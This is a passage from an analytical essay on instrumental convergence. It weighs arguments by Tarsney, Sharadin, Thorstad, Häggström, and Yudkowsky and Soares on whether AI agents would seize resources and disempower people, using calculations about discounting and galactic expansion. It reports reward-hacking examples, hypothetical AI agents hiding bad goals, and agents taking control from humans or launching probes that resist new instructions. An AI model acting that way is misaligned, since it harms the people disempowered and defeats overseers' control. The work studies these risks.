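The agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Neither position is more powerful in a sense that predicts what an unknown agent will choose. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions, by power or anything else, predicts the choices of random agents in every case.

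So he concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may not predict much. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Agents with nearly any goal would find such power attractive, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to get it. In a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for such power and seeking it is risky, the thesis may be of little predictive use.

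This exception fits Bostrom's singleton, an agent with no serious rival. It also suggests that convergence could be a poor guide to what agents do while they are weak, and a better one if any of them ever came close to a singleton's power.

### Rather than what?

Sharadin says in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument also depends on what it means for an action to promote a goal. Bostrom seems to mean that the action raises the chances of achieving it. Sharadin asks what we are comparing those chances with.

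It can be hard to say whether an action promotes a goal. Suppose a job applicant will get the job if she writes to the head of department or the dean, but not if she writes to the president of the college. If she doesn't write to the head of department, she will write to the dean. Writing to the head of department guarantees her the job but doesn't raise her chances, because she would have got it anyway. Sharadin's solution is to always name the alternative. Writing to the head of department promotes her goal compared with writing to the president, but not compared with writing to the dean.

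A harmless claim can sound frightening when it leaves out the alternative. For almost any goal he might have, a man called Brett has a reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison. His neighbours should worry about this only if they expect him to face that choice.

Sharadin applies the same test to extreme amounts of resources. Almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but that isn't dangerous if agents rarely face such a choice. A reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous, but he argues that many goals don't provide one. If someone wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, a million dollars makes success no more likely than one dollar does. A very large fortune would prevent someone who wants to belong to the middle class from doing so.

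He suggests that if every agent, including artificial ones, received a basic income, none would face a choice between extreme resources and none at all. This might satisfy an agent that wanted gum, but a paperclip maximiser would still want more resources after spending its income on wire.

Sharadin is right to test the claim about vast scale by comparing extreme resources with moderate ones, but his conclusion is too quick for goals that an agent can never be sure it has achieved. Bostrom's machine with 32 paperclips gains a little confidence from each extra check, so extreme resources give it a slightly better chance of success than moderate ones. If anything that raises the chances of success gives an agent a reason, the machine has a reason to acquire extreme resources. The gum example avoids this partly because the goal has to be achieved "right now", which leaves no time to use a fortune.

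Such a reason may still be too weak to matter. Sharadin argues in a companion paper that any dangerous convergent reasons are probably very weak, and that even a tiny penalty or risk would stop the machine from checking further. So for goals of this kind, the disagreement is more about whether anything the agent cares about would outweigh the small benefit of extra resources than about whether they would help at all.

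### How training picks goals

None of these authors claims that developers choose goals at random. Tarsney says explicitly that he hasn't argued that real agents' goals will be anything close to random. A random draw can represent an observer's ignorance of an agent's goals, but it doesn't describe how training produces them. Similarly, a visitor who knows nothing about a restaurant might think every dish equally likely to be on the menu, even though the cook didn't choose the dishes at random.

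Training favours behaviour that earned rewards, so when an agent learns the wrong goal, that goal is usually related to what the developers rewarded. Thorstad cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then harvested every tree in new environments. If training had assigned rewards at random, the first agent would have been as likely to learn to stare at a wall as to collect keys.

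Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations. He points out that language models can explain why hoarding the keys would be wrong. He also asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model understands what people want, but a chat reply is weak evidence of how a system would act over a long period with real resources to gain.

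We therefore can't conclude that three in four trained agents would gather resources just because three in four goals favour the blue door. Training could make the true share much lower, for instance if developers consistently penalised agents for taking more than a task required. It could also make the share higher, because resources help with so many tasks that an agent may come to value them for their own sake. The agent came to value the keys in roughly this way, after at first needing them only to open the chests.

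## Goals that give other people some weight

Thorstad writes that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The money would help him with many of his goals, but he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and a robbery would damage all three. He admits that he sometimes bends his scruples, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a great gain.

An agent can want resources and still leave them with the people who hold them, because a resource may help with one goal, but what the agent does depends on all its goals. It also matters how much the agent seeks. Nearly everyone pursues some money, but far fewer people would seriously harm others to get it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most of them find world domination unappealing.

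Yudkowsky would question that last piece of evidence. In his 2024 MIRI essay about the Sun, he considers a friend who seems to have no wish to rule the universe, and points out that nobody has ever offered it to him. He says some people would do nothing with such an offer, but fewer than the number who now seem unambitious. This objection is weaker against the bank example, because people do get chances to steal and often pass them up.

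An agent with several goals won't necessarily gather less. Yudkowsky suggests that training might give a machine a utility function with a hundred pieces. If one of them could always be served better by a little more energy, the machine would want to enclose the whole Sun in collectors. In their page on convergence, Yudkowsky and Soares picture a superintelligence that cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things" and gathers resources for whichever of them it can never fully satisfy. As with the clip maker that also wanted staples, extra goals restrain an agent only if gathering resources would harm those goals, as a robbery would harm some of Thorstad's goals.

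### Too little weight on people, or too much on something else

Thorstad gives the example of an AI system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. Such a system would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. He describes two much worse faults. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", it may care about people a good deal, but it values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm.

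One inequality covers both. Let *G* be what the agent's other goals would gain if it took control from people, *D* the harm this would do to them, and *w* the weight the agent gives to that harm. The agent takes control if

*G* > *w* × *D*

For a single choice the two faults are equivalent, since halving *w* has the same effect as doubling *G*. They differ as the agent becomes more capable, because *G* can grow while *w* stays the same. Suppose a machine values each paperclip at 1 and people's freedom at 10²⁰. While it runs one factory that makes a billion clips a day, it would need 270 million years to make clips worth that much, so it has no reason to harm anyone. Then it learns how to mine the whole planet, which has enough iron for about 2 × 10²⁷ clips. The gain is now 20 million times the value it puts on people's freedom. Its developers could have watched it behave well for years before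 this, even though its goals never changed.

Thorstad finds three reasons in the literature to expect either fault. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. One program, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red brick's top, so it turned the brick on end and let it fall. Second, a system may learn a goal that works in training but goes wrong elsewhere, like the agent that came to value keys. Third, developers may fail to notice a bad goal, because large models are hard to interpret and a system with such a goal might hide it.

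He accepts that all of this happens to some degree, but he doesn't think anyone has shown it would happen on the scale a catastrophe requires. Many of the examples come from very simple systems whose developers had to write the goal as a formula, whereas a language model can understand what people mean by an instruction.

His example is GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone tumours for the sake of cancer research. That 2024 model's answer is better evidence of what it understood than of what it would do. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, illustrates the difference with a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win at Go. The machine could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, and would probably react with "Yes, but so what". In the inequality, moral understanding gives an agent an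 accurate *D* but doesn't determine *w*.

Developers reward models for acting on moral reasons as well as for reciting them, so models may come to give those reasons more weight as they understand them better, which supports Thorstad's view. But he says less about goals that a system hides. He also concludes only that nobody has shown either fault to be likely, which is weaker than showing that they are unlikely.

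### The price of sparing the Earth

A very rich agent might not need to care about people much. The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with area π*r*², where *r* is the planet's radius. At the Earth's distance *d*, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with area 4π*d*². The Earth's share is therefore

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = *r*² / 4*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An agent that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave Earth its sunlight by giving up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy.

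Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is the best-known defender of the view that small preferences about human survival would be decisive. He argued for it in the comments under Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. According to that discussion, even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep humans alive using much less than a trillionth of its resources, with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from them. Even a tiny preference for people to live, or for them to die, would therefore outweigh anything the agent might gain by taking their matter and energy.

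How much abundance helps depends on the agent's main goal. Suppose two agents' incomes are measured in units of the Sun's total output, and every star in the Milky Way is as bright as the Sun. One agent values every unit equally, while the other values the logarithm of its total income, so each further unit matters less to it.

| What the agent owns | Share of income it gives up for the Earth | Loss if every unit counts equally | Loss if value is the logarithm of income |
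|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 1.8 × 10⁻²¹ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻²¹ |

A paperclip maximiser is like the first agent. If it spares the Earth, it makes the same number fewer clips however many stars it owns, so getting richer doesn't make it more willing to do so. For the second agent, the loss matters less as it grows. Once it owns the galaxy, it will spare the Earth even if the weight it gives other people is 250 billion times smaller than the weight needed when it owned only the Sun. A tiny weight is therefore a much better protection against an agent with diminishing returns than against a pure maximiser.

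Sunlight may also be the least of what a machine gives up by sparing the Earth. A machine that starts on the Earth can at first reach little else. One reader of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay, points out that more energy early on would let the machine launch more probes sooner, and so reach more stars before cosmic expansion carries them away. If stripping the Earth let a paperclip maximiser launch its probes a year earlier, it would gain the three or so galaxies that move out of reach each year, which are worth vastly more to it than the light that falls on one planet.

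Stripping the Earth may not save much time. In the version of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan where the probes brake with fusion rockets, the launchers need six hours of the Sun's output, and leaving the Earth its share of sunlight would add about ten millionths of a second. The delay that matters would come earlier, while the machine was still getting off the planet, which is also when people are most able to interfere. The comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* acknowledge that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict with them.

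### An agent with no weight at all

An agent that gives people no weight won't give up even a little to spare them. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the example of asking Bernard Arnault for $77.18. Arnault could buy a $77 biscuit if he wanted to, but Yudkowsky thinks whether he buys it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on his $170 billion. Even if Arnault spent $77 each on things at random, he would run out of money before he had paid for three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

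Yudkowsky adds that an agent that did care wouldn't need a large Solar System. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. (Growing their food takes much more.)

Readers on LessWrong criticized the comparison. One pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, about one part in 1,700 of his fortune, so a prediction that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Others answered that he gives to causes he chooses, and that a machine could choose from many causes besides humanity. Another reader changed the story so that Arnault seizes a company you own, which earns $77 a year, and builds it into one that earns $170 billion a year. You ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. That request seems much easier to grant,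 because you are asking to keep something you already had.

These stories work because the real Arnault presumably has some sympathy for other people. They bear on whether an AI would give people any weight, whereas Yudkowsky was asking what happens if it gives them none. He is right on that narrow question, and several of his critics agreed.

An agent whose goals give other people no weight might still leave them alone if they had something worth trading for. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country gets the same food as before, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. But the calculation assumes that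 both countries continue to exist. It leaves out the option of taking Sylvania's land, and the possibility that Sylvania's people produce less than they need to live. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their owners sent many of them to the glue factory.

One critic replied that this shows only that trade might fail to protect people, not that it will, and that seizing the Earth would also use up resources because people would fight back. Yudkowsky's defenders expect a superintelligence to have weapons too advanced for resistance to matter. This part of the dispute is about technology, so arguments about goals can't settle it.

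### Would trained systems care a little?

Horses still exist because some people like having them around. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that humanity would be saved in the same way only if a machine enjoyed having people around more than whatever else it could build from the same matter. He thinks nobody yet knows how to make such a machine.

The hopeful argument is that people care at least slightly about all sorts of things, and AI systems learn from what people write. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the idea of "free people getting what they want" comes up fairly often in human writing. A system might pick it up as one preference among billions and devote a billionth of the universe to it.

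They doubt this for three reasons. Picking up preferences from one's surroundings seems to them like a human quirk, perhaps a product of peer pressure and tribal life. Preferences also interfere with one another, so someone who loves nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children. And a machine that wanted to preserve people might want to edit them first.

The remaining reason is that a goal such as "let people have what they want" can be interpreted in many ways. A machine could grant every wish, including a wish to end the world. It could hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, or it could count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them because they are the most numerous animals.

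Yudkowsky and Soares therefore distinguish between giving all human values a low weight and giving weight to only some of them. If a machine had every human value except the love of novelty, it might make people live the same best day over and over. The argument that a machine would spare people because doing so takes few resources works only if the machine cares about people as they are. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* imagines a machine that prefers a world with one more happy human in it, other things being equal. If it preferred some particular pattern of brain activity even more, it might cover the planet with chips that reproduce just that pattern. Another commenter asks why a machine that devotes a trillionth of its concern to protecting the weak couldn't devote another trillionth to watching its enemies suffer.

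These examples better support the claim that a slightly caring machine could give people bad lives than the claim that it would kill them all, since people survive in several of them. The examples are also imagined, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. Nobody has measured how often training produces a concern for people that would last after a system stopped needing them, so confident claims on either side go beyond the evidence.

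### Mixed human motives

People are our only example of agents with general intelligence, and they fit the theory badly. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, lists "the messy case of human motivations" as one of four challenges to the orthogonality and convergence theses. He finds all four "far from conclusive" but thinks they justify caution about predictions based on the theory.

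In his later paper, Häggström describes human goals as messy. People lack a clear view of their own final goals, if they have any. They try one purpose in life after another until something suits them, and others can influence them fairly easily. Häggström thinks that one of the closest human equivalents of a paperclip maximiser is a drug addict who robs his old mother to pay for the next dose. The addict may still love her, in which case his problem is that his craving swamps his concern for her, not that he gives her too little weight.

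Thorstad's bank example may therefore rely on a human trait that machines won't share. People may stay honest partly because their goals are vague and open to pressure from others. An agent with clear goals would tend to keep whatever weights it started with. Häggström explains why with a paperclip maximiser that considers whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. It can judge only by its current goal, so it asks which choice would lead to more clips and nearly always decides not to change.

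The same reasoning should protect a small weight on people's welfare. An agent that cared about people slightly would have a reason against any change to its goals that would leave them worse off. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares mostly don't expect such a weight to survive once a machine starts to reflect on and modify itself. The two views are consistent only if the weight starts out as a loose inclination, as it seems to in people, rather than a settled goal.

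Häggström considers one way a machine could come to care about people whatever goal it began with. This would require that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them makes the agent act on them. He is sceptical that all three hold, and points out that even if they do, people might not survive. If the true morality required maximising pleasure, a superintelligence would turn all the matter it could into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so it would convert them too.

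### Survival and a share of the resources

Bostrom proposed a compromise for that case, which Häggström calls astonishing. The accessible universe would become hedonium, except for a preserve the size of the Milky Way, where people could build civilisations that last for billions of years. Such a preserve is very different from survival on one planet, although both take only a tiny part of what the agent could have. In the table, all stars again count as equally bright.

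| What people keep | Compared with the Sun's output | Share of the reachable stars' output |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to run eight billion bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| The Earth's sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ |
| The Sun | 1 | 10⁻²¹ |
| The Milky Way | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

An agent with the whole reachable universe would give up a smaller share of its resources by leaving people the Milky Way than an agent with only the Sun would give up by leaving the Earth its light. But Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale for people to lose all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe, even if they lived happily in what was left. Someone could agree with Christiano about survival and still agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about this loss.

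An agent that spares the Earth, or even the galaxy, still gathers nearly everything else. It would leave people more only if it kept valuing further gains to them. Whether a small weight then gives them a small share depends again on diminishing returns. Suppose an agent gives people a billionth of the weight it gives its own project, and values what each side gets at the logarithm of the amount. It does best by dividing resources in proportion to the weights, which would give people about 20 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. If each additional galaxy instead adds the same value as the last, the agent always values a galaxy a billion times more for its own project than for people, and it gives them none.

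## Wanting results soon, and when to use, invest or store

A paperclip maximiser that wants its clips within the year has no use for a star that its probes would take a thousand years to reach. Impatience can therefore limit how much an agent gathers even if its goal has no limit. Turner and colleagues allowed for this by restricting their conjecture about gathering resources to agents that discount later rewards very little. The limit also depends on how much the agent could gain by waiting.

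### When waiting pays

Consider an agent that has no rivals and values every clip equally. Four yearly rates determine what it should do with one unit of its stock:

- *r* is how fast the unit grows if the agent invests it.
- *g* is how fast a unit's usefulness grows while the agent waits, for example because the agent is learning to make clips from less metal.
- *ρ* is the discount rate, at which later clips lose value for the agent.
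- *h* is the risk of losing the unit, whether through theft, an accident or the agent's own destruction.

Using the unit now is worth 1. If the agent waits for a short time Δ*t* and then uses it, the result is worth about

1 + (*g* − *ρ* − *h*)Δ*t* after storing the unit, or

1 + (*r* + *g* − *ρ* − *h*)Δ*t* after investing it.

If a unit's usefulness stays the same, the agent should invest it as long as *r* is greater than *ρ* + *h*. If the agent has nothing to invest in, it should store the unit as long as *g* is greater than *ρ* + *h*. Otherwise it should use the unit now. Investing is better than storing whenever both are possible and equally safe, so storing mostly suits an agent that has run out of investments, like the farmer whose fields are full.

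An agent invests if its stock grows by 5 per cent a year, it discounts at 2 per cent and the risk of loss is 1 per cent. If the risk rises to 4 per cent, the agent uses everything at once, although it is no more impatient. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) points out that a constant discount rate can stand for a constant chance that the agent will die at each step, so an agent with no impatience will still act impatiently in a dangerous place.

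Risk has to be high to outweigh compound growth. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* describes a donor who invests $1,000 at 5 per cent a year instead of giving it away. After 200 years the fund holds $17 million. If the trustees have a 2 per cent chance each year of losing everything, the fund has less than one chance in fifty of lasting that long, but the expected sum is still about $300,000.

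The rule looks only a short way ahead, so it would reject a fruit tree that bears nothing for five years. It works when growth slows down steadily. For an investment that pays off late, the agent has to compare whole plans. If using the unit at time *T* would give *B*(*T*) clips, the best date is the one with the highest value of

*B*(*T*) × e^(−(*ρ* + *h*)*T*)

### A unit that doubles

Suppose that in each period, a unit of metal can either double or become one clip. The agent has one unit and ten periods, and at the end it turns whatever is left into clips.

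| What the agent converts in each period | Clips after ten periods |
|---|---|
| Everything, at once | 1 |
| Half of its stock | 6 |
| A tenth of its stock | 402 |
| Nothing until the end | 1,024 |

In the second row, the agent keeps half its metal each period, and that half doubles back to one unit. It makes half a clip in each of the ten periods and one more from the unit left at the end. Even the agent that converts only a tenth each period makes less than half the clips it could have made, because each early clip uses metal that would have doubled many times.

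Let *d* be the value of a clip one period from now, relative to a clip today. Each period of waiting multiplies the value of the stock by 2*d*.

| *d* | Value of 1,024 clips in ten periods | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | Invest to the end |
| 0.9 | 357 | Invest to the end |
| 0.6 | 6.2 | Invest to the end |
| 0.5 | 1 | All plans are equally good |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | Convert at once |

The agent's behaviour changes abruptly as it becomes less patient. With *d* at 0.51 it invests everything until the end, but with *d* at 0.49 it invests nothing. Risk raises the value of *d* at which the agent switches. With *d* at 0.6 and a 20 per cent chance of losing the stock in each period, waiting multiplies the value by 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the agent converts at once.

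An impatient agent isn't necessarily safer for those near it. If *d* is 0.4, it leaves other stars alone, but it has a strong reason to turn the nearest metal into clips today.

### Saving only part

Few people save everything they earn for decades and then spend it all on one day. The mathematician Frank Ramsey explained why in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), which asks how much of its income a nation should save. Attanasio, in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, traces the modern theory of optimal growth to this paper. In Ramsey's model, each extra pound the nation spends adds less enjoyment, until the nation reaches the greatest enjoyment it can obtain, which he called "bliss". He thought discounting, which gives later enjoyment less weight than earlier enjoyment, was "ethically indefensible", and at first he left it out.

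John Maynard Keynes gave him a short way to find the answer. Suppose the nation plans to save *z* pounds this year but spends one of them instead. It then reaches every later stage 1/*z* of a year late. In effect, it swaps 1/*z* of a year at bliss, *B*, for 1/*z* of a year at its present level of enjoyment, *U*. At the right level of saving, this loss exactly equals *u*, the enjoyment from the extra pound:

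*u* = (*B* − *U*) / *z*, so *z* × *u* = *B* − *U*

Ramsey applied this to a family with £500 a year. He assumed that bliss gives 8 units of enjoyment and that spending £200 gives 3. When the family spends £200, an extra pound of spending adds about a sixtieth of a unit, so they should save the other £300, since 300/60 = 8 − 3. He admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally recommend.

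Discounting can reverse the result. If the interest rate is above the discount rate, the nation saves and its spending rises until it reaches bliss. If it is below, the nation runs down its capital, borrows what it can and falls to bare subsistence. Ramsey considered wars and earthquakes his most serious omission, since they can destroy the savings as well as the interest.

An agent with a point of bliss stops gathering resources when it reaches that point, however patient it is, but a paperclip maximiser has no such point. Diminishing returns also change how an agent responds to progress. A paperclip maximiser that expects better technology has a reason to wait for it. Ramsey's nation, whose returns diminish, has a reason to save less because income will be easier to come by later, but it also has a reason to save more because inventions may give it new wants.

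### A limit on the stock

An agent may also run out of things to own. In *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction*, Camacho, Ruan and Zou (2025) add an upper limit on capital to Ramsey's problem. They have the Earth's finite resources in mind, but the reachable universe sets a limit too. In their model, each unit of capital produces the same output every year and wears out at a constant rate, and people benefit less from each extra unit they consume.

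Suppose capital yields 10 per cent a year and wears out at 4 per cent, which leaves 6 per cent. Suppose also that the value of an extra unit of consumption falls with the square root of the amount consumed. The formulas of Camacho and colleagues then give three kinds of behaviour:

| Discount rate | What happens to the stock |
|---|---|
| Below 6 per cent | It grows to the limit and stays there |
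| Between 6 and 8 per cent | It shrinks, though the agent still replaces part of what wears out |
| 8 per cent or more | It shrinks by 4 per cent a year, because the agent invests nothing |

Starting from a tenth of the limit, an agent that discounts at 1 per cent reaches the limit after about 52 years, and one that discounts at 4 per cent after about 82. Below the threshold, therefore, a more impatient agent takes longer to own everything but ends up owning just as much. An agent that discounts at 5.9 per cent still eventually owns everything, but the stock of one that discounts at 6.1 per cent dwindles away.

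This sharp divide depends on the last unit of capital yielding as much as the first. If an agent makes the best investments first, the return falls as its stock grows. As Ramsey showed, saving then stops when the return falls to the discount rate, so a slightly less patient agent ends up with a slightly smaller stock. Matter in space could fit either description, because stars are much alike but the nearest ones are quicker to reach.

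### Does discounting stop expansion?

Suppose an agent discounts the future at a constant rate while its probes spread through space. The probes can't travel faster than light, so the amount of matter they have reached grows only as a power of time, such as its cube. Discounting reduces the value of later matter by the same proportion every year, which eventually outweighs any such growth. Sending more probes might therefore seem to stop being worthwhile after some date.

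Bostrom rejects this conclusion in a note to his 2012 paper. Let a probe cost *C* and bring in *R* after a delay of *L* years. If the agent plans to launch it *t* years from now, the launch is worth

*R*e^(−*ρ*(*t* + *L*)) − *C*e^(−*ρt*) = e^(−*ρt*) × (*R*e^(−*ρL*) − *C*)

today. The launch date appears only in the factor in front, which is always positive, so it can't turn a gain into a loss. If a probe is worth launching now, an identical probe will be worth launching in 100 million years. The agent cares very little today about what it will gain from that later probe, but it cares just as little about the cost.

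Bostrom's argument holds "modulo a constant factor", as he puts it in brackets. That factor is e^(−*ρL*), and it can be extremely small. Even if discounting never stops an expansion that has begun, it can make the first launch a bad investment. This table shows how many times smaller a return becomes after a delay, at 1 per cent a year:

| Delay in years | Return divided by |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 |
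| 1,000 | 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 10⁴³ |

The last number is ten billion times the number of grams in the Sun. With a delay of 10,000 years, a one-gram probe would have to bring in far more than a star's mass to be worth sending.

Two of Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes weigh as much as 70 million clips, and a star like the Sun has enough matter for 2 × 10³³. For an agent that discounts future clips at 1 per cent a year, using the probes to reach the star is worthwhile if the delay is under about 5,900 years. An average reachable galaxy has 25 billion times as much matter in its stars, but this extends the longest worthwhile delay only to about 8,300 years. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away, so probes travelling at half the speed of light would take five million years to get there. An agent would send them only if its discount rate were below about 0.002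 per cent a year.

The same agent could still take over the whole Milky Way in short hops, even though it would never launch a probe straight to the far side. Neighbouring stars are only a few light years apart. If a probe needs 100 years to reach the next star and start an industry there, a 1 per cent discount rate divides the return by only 2.7, which hardly matters when the return is more than 10²⁵ times the investment. The agent can then make the same easy decision at each new outpost. Because impatience limits the length of a single jump, an agent that discounts at 1 per cent would probably stop at the edge of its own galaxy.

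The agent would have to be much more impatient to stay at home. With a delay of 100 years, the next star is worth reaching unless the discount rate is nearly 60 per cent a year or higher. The delay may be longer at the start because the agent first has to invent the probes. Bostrom mentions that a very high discount rate could discourage an agent from developing a technology. If the research takes a thousand years, an agent that discounts at 1 per cent will still begin it, but one that discounts at 10 per cent won't.

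An impatient agent would also use most of what it gathers straight away. The rule for investing applies to each unit of matter separately. The few tonnes that go into the next probe bring an enormous return, while nearly all the other matter can bring no further return, so the agent turns it into clips. An agent with a 1 per cent discount rate would therefore keep sending probes after the first three centuries, even though its total would then grow by less than 1 per cent a year if its territory grows with the cube of time. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) models a similar pattern, in which a front of probes moves outward while life settles the matter behind it and, after a fixed delay, starts converting that matter into radiation. The model assumes this order of events, so it doesn't show that such an agent would choose it.

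### Other kinds of impatience

Bostrom's calculation uses the form of discounting that economists prefer, in which value falls by the same proportion every year. People often behave differently. Lattimore and Hutter cite evidence that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but once the 30 days have passed they would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. Hyperbolic discounting, in which a delay of *L* years divides a return by 1 + *κL*, produces such reversals. With *κ* at 0.01, the agent starts out about as impatient as one that discounts at 1 per cent a year. But a delay of 10,000 years divides its returns by only 101, and the journey to Andromeda divides them by about 50,000, so this agent would send the probes.

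Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, warn against assuming that a rational machine would discount the future the way economists usually assume. The definition of rationality doesn't require it, and they think a rational machine probably wouldn't. A machine that discounts hyperbolically can foresee that its later self will disagree with its present plans, so it has a reason to limit what its later self can change, for example by launching probes that won't accept new instructions.

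The effect of a delay also depends on whether discounting follows calendar time or experienced time. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that an advanced civilisation could slow down its minds or switch them off for a while. If it discounts by experienced time, it could sleep through the journey and the delay would hardly matter. This works only if it gives up nothing else by sleeping, and the risk of loss still builds up each year it sleeps.

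Sandberg and colleagues expect old civilisations to be patient anyway. A civilisation that has removed most threats to its existence has less reason to discount the future, and those that remain impatient don't start projects that take millions of years. Any agent we found working among the galaxies would therefore probably be patient. We can't infer from this how patient a newly built machine would be, since its designers could give it any discount rate.

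### Deadlines

With a fixed deadline, the agent in the doubling example invests everything until the last moment. Ramsey found a less extreme pattern for a person with a limited lifespan, who may save at first and go in for "splashing" later. A deadline also strictly limits how far away useful resources can be. If only clips that exist within 1,000 years count, anything more than 1,000 light years away is useless.

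The agent may have to switch earlier if production takes time. Suppose that in each period, a machine can either build a copy of itself or make one clip. If all the machines copy themselves for *s* periods and make clips for the rest of ten, the total is

2^*s* × (10 − *s*)

The agent makes the most clips, 512, by switching after eight or nine periods. With a hundred periods, it switches after 98 or 99.

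An agent whose deadline keeps moving can put off its reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the present step and the next one. It can take a reward of 1/2 now, or wait and take 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after that, and so on. It waits for the 2/3, but at the next step it can see the 3/4 coming, so it waits again, and it never gets anything. An agent that discounts rewards by a tenth per step waits for the 3/4 and takes it.

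### Investing for ever

Perfect patience can have the same result. If the doubling example had no ten-period limit and the agent didn't discount, it could always get twice as many clips by waiting one more period, so it would never make any. In a similar example from 1983, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), the philosopher John Pollock asked when the owner of a bottle of EverBetter Wine should drink it if the wine goes on improving for ever.

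Economists ran into this problem when they tried to plan for an endless future. Potužák reports an argument by Olson and Bailey that people who earned interest and didn't discount would put off all consumption forever. Koopmans, in *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth*, found a version in which the population keeps growing and the planner counts everyone's enjoyment. Delaying a splurge always makes it worth more, because more people will be there to enjoy it. He called this the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. According to Rendall, in *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*, economists often use the paradox as a reason to discount.

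No plan is best. Converting after a hundred periods is worse than converting after a hundred and one, and every such plan is better than never converting. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe six puzzles about infinite decisions and say that none has a universally accepted solution. A satisficer would avoid the problem of choosing when to convert, since it could settle for any date that gave it enough clips.

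A little discounting is enough to end the waiting with Lattimore and Hutter's rewards, which never exceed 1, but the doubling agent keeps waiting unless *d* is below one half. A small risk of loss doesn't stop it either. If the agent has a 1 per cent chance of losing everything in each period, waiting still multiplies the expected number of clips by 1.98. The agent therefore prefers to wait, even though its chance of still owning anything after a thousand periods is about one in 23,000.

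The doubling would eventually stop because the supply of matter is limited. An agent that starts with one gram would own all the stars in the reachable universe before its 180th doubling. It could then keep storing its matter, as long as it expected each unit to become more useful. It might expect this because computers need less energy in colder surroundings. But Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the universe will eventually stop cooling, so the agent would have a date to start using what it had stored.

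An agent waiting for a discovery may have no date at which it should stop. Suppose it sees a one-in-a-million chance each year of learning to make twice as many paperclips from the same matter. If it doesn't discount future paperclips, it should wait as long as its yearly risk of losing the matter is below one in a million. If it always sees that chance and the risk stays that low, it may never make a paperclip, even if it owns 20 billion galaxies.

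## Computing as much as possible, and whether to wait for a colder universe

An agent that wants to do as much computing as possible seems to have the strongest reason to store its resources. A computer can do more with each joule in colder surroundings, and the universe is cooling. Once such an agent has gathered all the matter it can reach, it might be able to compute more by leaving its fuel unused for a trillion years. The same would apply to any agent whose goal mainly requires computing, whether it wants digits of pi or simulated lives.

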